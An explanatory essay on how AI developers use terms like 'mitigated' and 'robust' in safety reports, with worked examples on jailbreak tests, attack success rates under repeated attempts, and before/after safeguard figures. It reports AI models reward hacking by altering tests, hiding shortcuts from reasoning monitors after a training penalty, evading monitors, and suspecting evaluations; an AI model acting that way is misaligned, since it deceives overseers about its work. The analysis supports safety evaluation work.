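# Operational definitions for "mitigated", "robust" and similar terms in AI safety reporting

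## Safety reports and the words they use for success

An efficacy term is a word used to claim that a protective measure works, such as "effective", "robust", "mitigated" or "controlled". Companies that develop large AI models use these terms when they release a model and tell the public what they did about its dangers. The protective measures are called safeguards, which in AI means anything intended to prevent or limit harm from a system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or using a filter to block its answers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, for example, it judged the model able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It also described the model as more robust than earlier ones. A reader who wants to check the claim about robustness needs to know what test result would have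 made it false, but safety reports often omit this.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to report the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they applied. System cards developed from the model card, a short sheet that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed for listing a model's intended use, its evaluation data and similar facts. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from four developers and concludes that system cards now work as public arguments for release, in which the developer has to persuade readers that it tested and mitigated enough to release the model under stated conditions.

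Safety reports vary in length and in what developers call them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model sold with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. xAI describes its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) as a "model card" in the introduction. Google splits its reporting between a model card and a separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts as 14 and 217 pages.

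A safety framework is the policy behind the card. In it, the developer commits, ahead of any particular model, to test for certain risks and apply certain safeguards if it finds them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the usual parts: capability levels at which a model without further mitigations could pose severe risk, a procedure for detecting when a model reaches one, and mitigations prepared in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such levels, High and Critical. A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, such safeguards are also required during development.

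Anthropic also publishes risk reports. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a risk report covers all of the company's models at a given date and explains how their capabilities, the threats and the mitigations relate to one another. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of July 15.

The developer writes all of these documents and tends to run most of the tests in them. Anthropic, for example, states that it ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. The developer is also the first to act on the results, because it decides whether to launch. Outsiders review the results later and with less information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section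 in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Most readers have only the published text. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether developers' practices are adequate, and this will not change unless commitments become more specific and binding or someone independent oversees them.

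Publishing safety reports was at first largely a voluntary commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking public commitments, including one to the US government, by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Some jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have since added legal duties.

### Four claims from 2026

The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more robust than its predecessors". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card lists the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse and says they make catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Unknown pervasive misalignment means that a model has unintended aims across many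 situations and its developer hasn't noticed. In a web post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says it believes the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

To test these claims, a reader would need to know what the developer tested, what it compared the result with (the comparator), how hard the testers tried to make the safeguard fail, and what result counted as a pass (the threshold). On their own, the claims include little of this information.

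| Claim | What was tested | Against what | How hard | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "more robust" (OpenAI) | Robust to what is missing | Earlier models, none named | Missing | None; "significantly" may or may not be meant statistically |
| "low, but still not negligible" (Anthropic) | Five groups of protections, no test of them | By implication, the same model unprotected | Missing | No figure for "low" or "negligible" |
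| "somewhat likely to be mitigated" (Anthropic) | Neither the measures nor their required effect | Missing | Missing | No figure for "somewhat likely" |
| "sufficiently minimize" (OpenAI) | All of Astra's safeguards together | The company's own framework | Missing | "Sufficiently", with no result attached |

OpenAI backs its headline sentence about Astra with a good deal of detail. It names the threat, jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse, and the comparator, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's robustness chapter describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. The other uses automated attackers that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers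 (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests) that protect the model in production, and warns that the results concern one layer of defence.

The fixed prompt set is weaker evidence for "more robust" than it looks, because OpenAI had attacker models generate the prompts with instructions to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected for that reason. It took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, which guards against Astra having learned the attacks but doesn't remove the earlier models' disadvantage. Attackers that adapt to the model being tested give a better comparison, and Astra improved there too, so the comparative claim has real support. But the jailbreak tests have no score at which a model counts as robust, or at which OpenAI would have withheld the word.

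Anthropic's description of the risk as "low, but still not negligible" is harder to trace to evidence. The chemical and biological evaluations in the same chapter help show how large the danger is by measuring what the model can do, in several cases using a version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic refers readers to its risk report for an explanation of why the protections leave the risk low.

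A claim of robustness can also depend on a series of comparisons with earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the first Fable model and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, it said the safeguards were as robust as those in 5.1, although they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported. The drop could mean that the classifiers now block fewer harmless requests by mistake, or that they let more harmful ones through. By calling the safeguards "as robust", Anthropic assures readers that they do not let more harmful requests through, but that assurance depends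 on the comparison with 5.1, and so on the June judgment that the same safeguards were robust "enough".

Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon has a different gap. Mowshowitz quotes the model card's statement that red-team results (from testers who play the attacker) "satisfied required launch thresholds", which refers to a pass mark without specifying it. He makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he asks what higher score would have put the model over the company's next biological threshold. Meta's report on its model Muse Spark at least separates the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. According to Samadi, Meta judged that the model's chemistry and biology capability probably reached a high-risk category without safeguards, and that the residual risk (what remains with safeguards in place) was acceptable. The comparison is clear, but "acceptable"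 still needs a test.

Two statements can seem to conflict even when both are true. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, OpenAI wrote of "our strongest safeguards yet" and also disclosed regressions in jailbreak resistance. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes both statements. They are consistent if "strongest" describes the whole set of protections and the regressions concern the model alone, but readers have to guess that OpenAI meant this.

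### Operational definitions

The idea of defining a word by a procedure comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that we know what we mean by length once we can state how we measure it, and that the concept is nothing more than those operations. He accepted the awkward consequence that length measured with a rod and length measured with beams of light are, strictly, two concepts, even where the numbers agree. By the same standard, an AI model's resistance to a fixed list of prompts and its resistance to an attacker who adapts would be two properties, and using "robust" for both would be questionable.

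An operational definition states an observable procedure and the result that makes a term apply. Two engineers can both accept a dictionary definition of "robust", such as "strong and able to withstand rough treatment", and still disagree about whether a particular filter is robust, because the definition includes no test that would settle the question.

The flaw in a bare threshold is less obvious because it contains a number, but whether a model meets it can depend on how many tries the attacker gets, which the threshold doesn't specify. For example, a rule might call a model robust if it resists at least 99% of attacks. Astra would pass on OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. It resisted 99.79% of the time on average, up from 96.23%. But the attacker could instead get 100 tries at the same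 target, with the model counted as resisting only if every try fails. If each try independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or about 19%, and the model would fall well short of the threshold. Real attempts are not independent, so the 19% is only an illustration.

The rule lacked a test protocol, which is a written procedure for what testers test, how, how often, and how they score the results. A protocol-linked definition is an operational definition that names one specific protocol and the result it requires. Anthropic already writes something close to this for dangerous capabilities. One test in the Fable 5.1 card, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and still get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic labels a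 model "low concern" if it meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method, and "high concern" if it does so by every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, so it did not reach even "low concern". Anyone who has the scores can check that verdict, but nobody can check the "low" in "low, but still not negligible" in the same way.

### Validity and reliability

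A definition this exact can still be unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of fitness, because an athlete and someone who never exercises can weigh the same. A scale whose reading jumped by several kilograms each time would be unreliable, and therefore no use for measuring weight or anything else.

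Anthropic doubts that scores on the DNA test are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work biologically. It notes that the automatic grading may fail some sound approaches and pass some useless ones, and it plans to drop the test. Test results can also be less valid when models suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

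Some reliability problems are small. When Anthropic updated the software for a test of virology knowledge, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful. Both models stayed far above the experts' average of 0.221, so they would have exceeded a threshold set there under either version, but a claim that one model was better than the other would not have held under both. Human judges can differ by much more. Of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0.

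### The question

There are two positions on when a developer may use words such as "mitigated" and "robust". Under fixed definition, each word is tied to a test protocol, and the developer may use it only after a stated result on a stated test. Under assessor's judgement, whoever judges the claim decides in each case what the word requires. The assessor may be the developer, an outside evaluator, an auditor or a regulator.

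## What "mitigated" can mean

To mitigate a danger is to make it less severe. The word doesn't specify what must become less severe, by how much, or whether the source of the danger must be removed. In safety reports, "mitigated" can have at least five meanings, and a single safeguard can satisfy some of them but not others.

| Sense | What has to be true | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
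| Applied | The developer put a measure in place | The measure is absent or switched off |
| Reduced | A measured quantity fell | The same test gives the same result without the measure |
| Within tolerance | The residual risk is below a stated limit | The residual risk is above the limit |
| Removed | The cause of the harm is gone | The harm comes back when someone gets round the measure |
| Contained | The cause remains, but something limits its effects | The harm is as great as it would have been without the measure |

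### One safeguard in five senses

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it answers 40 of them. The developer trains the model to refuse more often and adds a filter. The testers repeat the test and get 4 answers.

In the applied sense, the developer could have said "mitigated" as soon as it switched on the safeguards, before anyone repeated the test, and the claim would have been true even if the model had kept answering 40.

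The reduced sense also holds, and the developer can report the result in several ways. The relative reduction is the drop divided by the starting rate, (40 − 4) / 40, or 90%. The absolute reduction is 40% − 4%, or 36 percentage points. The remaining rate is 4%, or 40,000 answers per million such requests. All of these figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "90%" will probably picture a smaller remaining problem than a reader who sees "40,000".

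The relative figure doesn't show the starting rate. A model that went from 10 answers per 1,000 requests to 1 would also show a 90% reduction, but it would leave only 1,000 answers per million requests rather than 40,000. The absolute figure has the same weakness, since a fall from 100% to 64% is also 36 percentage points but leaves 640,000 answers per million. If a developer publishes the rates before and after the change, readers can calculate the other figures. Even then, the estimate of 40,000 assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that nobody tries again after a refusal.

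Whether the risk is within tolerance depends on the limit, which the example has not yet given. The model passes if the limit is 5 answers in 100 and fails if it is 1 in 100. A limit on answers is only a stand-in for a limit on risk, because risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. If 4 of the original 40 answers would have helped someone build a weapon, and the safeguards stopped the other 36, the number of answers would fall by 90% but nearly all of the serious risk would remain.

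The 4 remaining answers show that the cause is still there. Even a score of 0 would not prove that the cause was gone, because a model can keep the knowledge and no longer include it in its answers. Testers could check by removing the filter, undoing the refusal training and asking again. If the count returned to 40, the safeguards would have contained the problem without removing it.

Containment doesn't require the count to fall. A developer could leave the model answering 40 requests in 100 and let only vetted researchers use it. The test result would be the same, but the likely harm would be much smaller.

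### Residual risk in the companies' frameworks

The tolerance sense matters most for a decision to release a model, and it needs the most preparation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets out a procedure that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a set level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set level on the control indicator, and the developer must explain why that keeps the residual risk below the limit. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses.

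In the example, such a rule might be that if the model can correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about weapons, it may answer no more than 1 in 100 harmful requests. The model would fail if it still answered 4 in 100, however large the reduction.

None of the twelve company frameworks in that assessment scored 25% or higher for defining the risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The wording OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used since then has much the same gap.

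OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Minimize" alone would mean making the risk as small as possible, but "sufficiently" sets a limit on how much risk can remain, so the phrase fits the tolerance sense. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviews whether safeguards meet the standard, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In practice, the limit is whatever those people accept, although the *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to showing outsiders that the safeguards are sufficient.

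The wording may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still used the framework in September to rate Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a different kind of measure, keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research. Sandboxes contain a model that misbehaves but don't change its tendency to misbehave.

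Google's language is closer to the applied sense. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's framework as protocols that aim to "address" severe risks, and a developer can address a risk without reducing it. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Google says it cannot rule out that the "unmitigated model" is approaching several danger thresholds, including those for cyberattacks and biological information. Google says it has therefore "implemented mitigations" to ensure the model remains safe to use.

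Some of the trouble comes from the noun "mitigation", which refers to the measure itself, so even a useless filter counts as one. "Mitigated" suggests that the measure worked. Google's stated purpose, a model that remains safe, does suggest an acceptable level of risk, and separate parts of its report cover how much harmful use its safeguards address and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Any evidence that the safeguards reduced risk would be in those parts, though Google could truthfully say it had "implemented mitigations" without it.

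Anthropic described harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which could mean several things. Anthropic might expect its monitoring to contain a misaligned model, or it might expect the remaining risk to be tolerable. Removing the misalignment would be a stronger result than either. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, where the company publishes some of its highest-priority safety goals, contained no goal for alignment.

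Anthropic has come closer to stating a tolerance for misuse. In May 2026 it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards "strong enough" to prevent misuse of models like Claude Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). It planned a general release only after developing better safeguards. It may well have developed them before it called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough" in June, but neither phrase shows what result separates adequate safeguards from inadequate ones.

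### Results before and after safeguards

Showing that safeguards reduced something requires results with and without them, and companies have often published only one of the two. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reviewed what six developers had disclosed about their models. OpenAI did best: its o1 system card compared versions with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but didn't say how often they refused and reported no results with the safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards and wrote that refusals had increased, without giving a rate.

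Meta said it had detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users of Llama 3.1, but did not say which version it had tested. Alibaba's evaluation of Qwen-2 was cursory, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation in its model card for DeepSeek-V3. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other versions.

Some of this reporting has since improved, as in Meta's separate judgements for Muse Spark. But the review also found a problem that better disclosure alone would not solve. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Refusals in a "before" test make the model look less dangerous than it is. If the model in the worked example had refused half the requests it could answer in the first test, the true starting figure would be 80, and the reduction 95%. The developer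 would have understated both its safeguards' effect and the harm that would follow if they failed.

Bowen and colleagues then used four models to try to show what a regulator could learn from paired results. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refuse them. To measure the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that an automated classifier labelled unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

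| Model | Chemistry accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge but differed greatly in what they would output to a user. A test of knowledge alone would have missed this difference. Whether a model is suitable for release depends on the accuracy limit. If accuracy above 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, while OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled service. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four models might be suitable for release. The paper presents both interpretations without arguing for either limit.

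The study is weaker as a measurement of mitigation. It compares knowledge without safeguards to compliance with them, so it doesn't measure the same quantity before and after. By the paper's definition, a model without safeguards refuses nothing, which would put compliance at 100% before safeguards and the reduction at about half for GPT-4o and 85 to 90% for the other models. But nobody observed that 100%. The sample is also small, since 10 to 15% of 39 requests is four to six answers.

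Bowen and colleagues retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to be helpful regardless of the request. The models then refused much less and did as well as before on the chemistry questions. So, at least in those models, refusal training had only contained the underlying knowledge, not removed it.

Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that if a model can't help with a weapon, its developer can argue that it is safe without testing whether it refuses. They reply that refusal tests still show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. A developer in that position may be entitled to call the risk low, but if the model never had the ability, the safeguards didn't reduce the risk, so "mitigated" is the wrong word.

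### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Before-and-after figures don't help if they measure the wrong thing. Google reported a case of this in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour is reward hacking, where a model in training takes a shortcut to a high score, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to the section of Google's report that Cheng quotes.

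During the run, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, so the penalty succeeded by that measure. But features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 would be silent and 888 open. If hacks then increased by 26%, as the suspicious features did, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 silent and 801 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% figure is much larger because it counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut once where it used to mention it several times. The totals are a guess because suspicious features are not confirmed hacks, but the penalty looks ineffective under any plausible totals.

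Google didn't claim that it was. If a developer wanted to say "mitigated" after a run like this, the right endpoint would depend on the risk it had named. If the risk is that the model cheats, the endpoint is the number of shortcuts per task, which testers count by inspecting the solutions, whether or not the model mentions the shortcuts. If the risk is that cheating gets past someone reading the reasoning, the endpoint is the number of silent shortcuts per task. The share of shortcuts that are silent is a poor substitute, because it would also fall if the model took more open shortcuts and just as many silent ones. On the available evidence, both counts went up. The frequency of hacking terms fits neither risk, because writing about a shortcut does no harm and is how the developer finds out about it.

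Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the amount of hacking talk stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop talking about hacking. It also means that Google mitigated one problem in the strongest of the five senses, by removing the pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, though the shortcuts themselves are a separate problem.

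Reasoning can become less informative even without direct training against monitors. Google avoids such training, but Mowshowitz thinks monitoring is getting harder anyway and suspects that indirect pressure from training is one reason. He also notes that Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. An endpoint can also become available too late. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cheng points out, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

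### "Reported", "mitigated" and "fixed" in software security

Software security has separate words for some of the things that AI developers call "mitigated". If a web server has a flaw in one feature, its operator can turn the feature off or block the traffic that exploits it. Security engineers call this mitigation. The flaw is still in the code and becomes dangerous again if someone undoes either measure. Remediation, or fixing, means changing the code to remove the flaw. "Reported" means only that someone has told the people responsible for the software about the flaw.

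The difference between these words is large in Anthropic's own figures. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. It also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger as of November 2, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed.

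Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks the public entries down further. Without 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, 5,276 remain. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers, with no fix yet shown in the ledger, and had not yet reported another 193. About 4% of the remaining public entries were therefore fixed, or 0.6% of all findings. Counting reported findings as successes would put the share above 90%.

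A flaw described as "reported" may not exist. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. When VulnCheck wrote, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed most of a batch of 34 reports. They had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity.

The ledger's count of 217 fixes is best read as a minimum. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, disputes part of VulnCheck's reading and points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Public records also lag behind the work because finders usually keep a flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is ready, as Help Net Security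 explains. Even so, Anthropic added 15 fixes to the ledger between September 8 and November 2, while adding nearly 12,000 findings.

Disputes like this one are possible because "fixed" has a fairly clear test. An engineer can run the attack against the new version to see whether it still works, then read the changed code to see why. A developer that trains a model to refuse has no comparable code change to show, and the Llama 3 experiment suggests that the dangerous knowledge can survive the training. A security engineer would call such a model "mitigated", meaning that the flaw is still there.

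## What "robust" can mean

A robust system keeps working when something changes, but the word doesn't specify what has to keep working or which changes the system has to withstand. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls these questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argues that any test has to answer both. The paper is about the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust, but the same questions apply to a system card. In AI, "robust" has four main senses, depending on the answers.

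### Four senses

In the small-change sense, a system is robust if slightly altering an input doesn't change the output. Formally, a system f is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if its output f(x′) equals f(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. For a program that labels photographs, ε might be a change of up to 8 steps, on a scale of 256, in the brightness of each pixel. This is a strong condition because it fails if even one photograph altered within that limit gets a different label.

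No useful classifier can meet the condition for all inputs. Suppose someone turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog through a series of the smallest possible pixel changes. At least one of those changes must change the label. A claim of robustness in this sense therefore needs to state the share of inputs it covers as well as the distance, as in "the label is stable within ε for 90% of the test photographs". Stability is also different from accuracy, since a program that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly stable.

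Distance between inputs is harder to define for text than for photographs. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in "Is it safe to mix these drugs?" adds only two letters but should change the answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every letter and keep the meaning. Defining "robust" as resistance to small input changes therefore suits photographs better than requests to a language model.

In the changed-conditions sense, a system whose overall performance scores A under normal conditions and B under changed ones is robust if A − B is no more than d, the permitted drop. A program that reads X-rays might be right 95% of the time in the hospital where its developers trained it and 92% in one with a different scanner. It is robust if d is 5 percentage points, but not if d is 2. Tamponi and colleagues would permit less deviation where errors are more dangerous, as in clinical decisions.

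Whether a system counts as robust also depends on the measure of performance. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that picks videos for children, where showing a harmful video is worse than hiding a harmless one. Suppose the filter screens 1,000 videos, of which 100 are harmful. It approves 850 harmless videos and blocks 95 harmful ones, so it is right about 945 and lets 5 harmful videos through. Then the style of the videos changes, and the filter approves 880 harmless videos and blocks 65 harmful ones. It is still right about 945, so its accuracy hasn't dropped, but it now lets through 35 harmful videos, seven times as many as before.

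In the attack sense, a system is robust if people who try to make it fail seldom succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard that succeed under a given test protocol. When a hospital installs a new X-ray scanner, nobody is searching for images that the program misreads, but an attacker does search for inputs that cause errors. A system that is right 99.9% of the time in ordinary use can therefore fail nearly every time under attack. Tamponi and colleagues note that protection from attackers is crucial for self-driving cars but may not be for an epidemiologist's forecasts of viral spread.

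The broad sense comes from ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as a system's ability to keep its performance steady "under any circumstances". A note extends the circumstances to hardware failure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines performance as a "measurable result", which does little to narrow the definition. Read literally, the broad sense would exclude every system, because some circumstances, such as a fire, stop any computer from working.

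The 2021 ISO/IEC document also describes a workflow in which the developer states its robustness goals and measures, writes a test protocol, runs the tests and decides whether the system met the goals. It refers readers to the plan for a clinical investigation for what the protocol should contain. If the system fails, the developer can add goals or change the measures, which is sensible while the developer is still learning what to test. But a developer could follow the workflow, keep changing the measures until the system passed, and still report that the system had met its robustness goals.

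### Robust in one sense and fragile in another

Three imaginary filters show how much the senses of "robust" can differ. Each screens requests to a language model, and 1 request in 100 is harmful. The conditions change when users switch to a language the developer hadn't planned for.

| Filter | Small changes to a request | Accuracy before and after the switch | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
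| Allows everything | Decision never changes | 99%, then 99% | 100% |
| Blocks everything | Decision never changes | 1%, then 1% | 0% |
| Blocks whatever it doesn't recognise | A typing error can turn "allow" into "block" | 99%, then about 50% | 2% |

The filter that allows everything is perfectly robust to small changes and to the new language, but useless against an attacker. The filter that blocks unfamiliar requests resists attackers well, but it is sensitive to typing errors and rejects about half of harmless requests in the new language. The filter that blocks everything passes in all three columns, so a robustness claim also needs a minimum level of ordinary performance.

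Real techniques can involve a similar trade-off. Tamponi and colleagues report that batch normalisation, a common technique for training neural networks, improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. They also note that computer-vision researchers have sometimes used "robustness" to mean plain accuracy on photographs the model hasn't seen. Batch normalisation could therefore make a model more robust in that sense but less robust to attack.

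### Repeated attempts

The earlier 19% estimate for an attacker with 100 tries at Astra comes from a general formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and has no effect on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so the probability of at least one success is

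1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting an attack's chance of success per attempt to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. At 1%, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs 693, which is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand but a small one for a program.

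When attempts aren't independent, the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests and find that 1% of attempts succeed. Each request might work about once in 100 tries, in which case an attacker who repeats any one of them 100 times has the 63% chance the formula gives. Or one request might always work and the other 99 never, in which case an attacker who picks a request at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance, however many times they try. Using the average success rate in the formula overestimates this attacker's chance whenever some requests are more likely to work than others and each request's chance stays fixed.

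An estimate that assumes a constant chance of success per attempt is too low if the attacker learns from failure. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 43%, compared with 10% if the chance stays at 1%. A developer can counter this by closing an account after several blocked requests, which limits the number of attempts, k.

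*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports how repetition affects attempts to take over AI agents. When testers repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The formula predicts a larger rise. If attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance of success, the rate would pass 80% on the second try, since 1 − 0.43² is 82%. Some of the attacks were probably much less likely to work than others, which would explain the smaller rise.

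Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much unequal numbers of attempts can matter. They gave two of Meta's Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, many of which changed how random the answers were, and collected 49 answers per request under each setting. About 20% of individual answers complied at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that got at least one compliant answer out of 49 rose as the answers became more random.

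The extra randomness made many requests less likely to work but raised others from almost no chance of working to a small one. A 5% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 49 independent attempts. A developer that tested each request once would have found these settings about equally robust, even though a persistent attacker would have succeeded on more requests with the extra randomness.

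### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, every system faces the same attacks, which the testers chose in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the safeguard and adjusts to it. Suppose a developer collects 100 known attack prompts and builds a filter that blocks exactly those. In a fixed test of those prompts, the attack success rate is 0%. In an adaptive test, an attacker who knows how the filter works rewords one of the prompts and gets through. Both results are correct, because the fixed test measured how the filter handles 100 particular prompts, while the adaptive test measured how it handles the best prompt the attacker could find in the time available.

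If the adaptive attacker can also use the 100 old prompts, they will find at least as many weaknesses as the fixed test does. A good result on the adaptive test then implies a good result on the fixed test, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Fixed tests are still useful because another laboratory can repeat them and get about the same result. They also take few enough resources to run on every new version of a model. But they get easier once developers have trained against the prompts, and they can favour one model over another. OpenAI's fixed set, for example, favoured Astra over the older models that the attackers had practised on. An adaptive test is closer to what a real attacker does, but its result depends on the attacker's skill, time and access, so a definition that relied on one would also have to grade the attackers.

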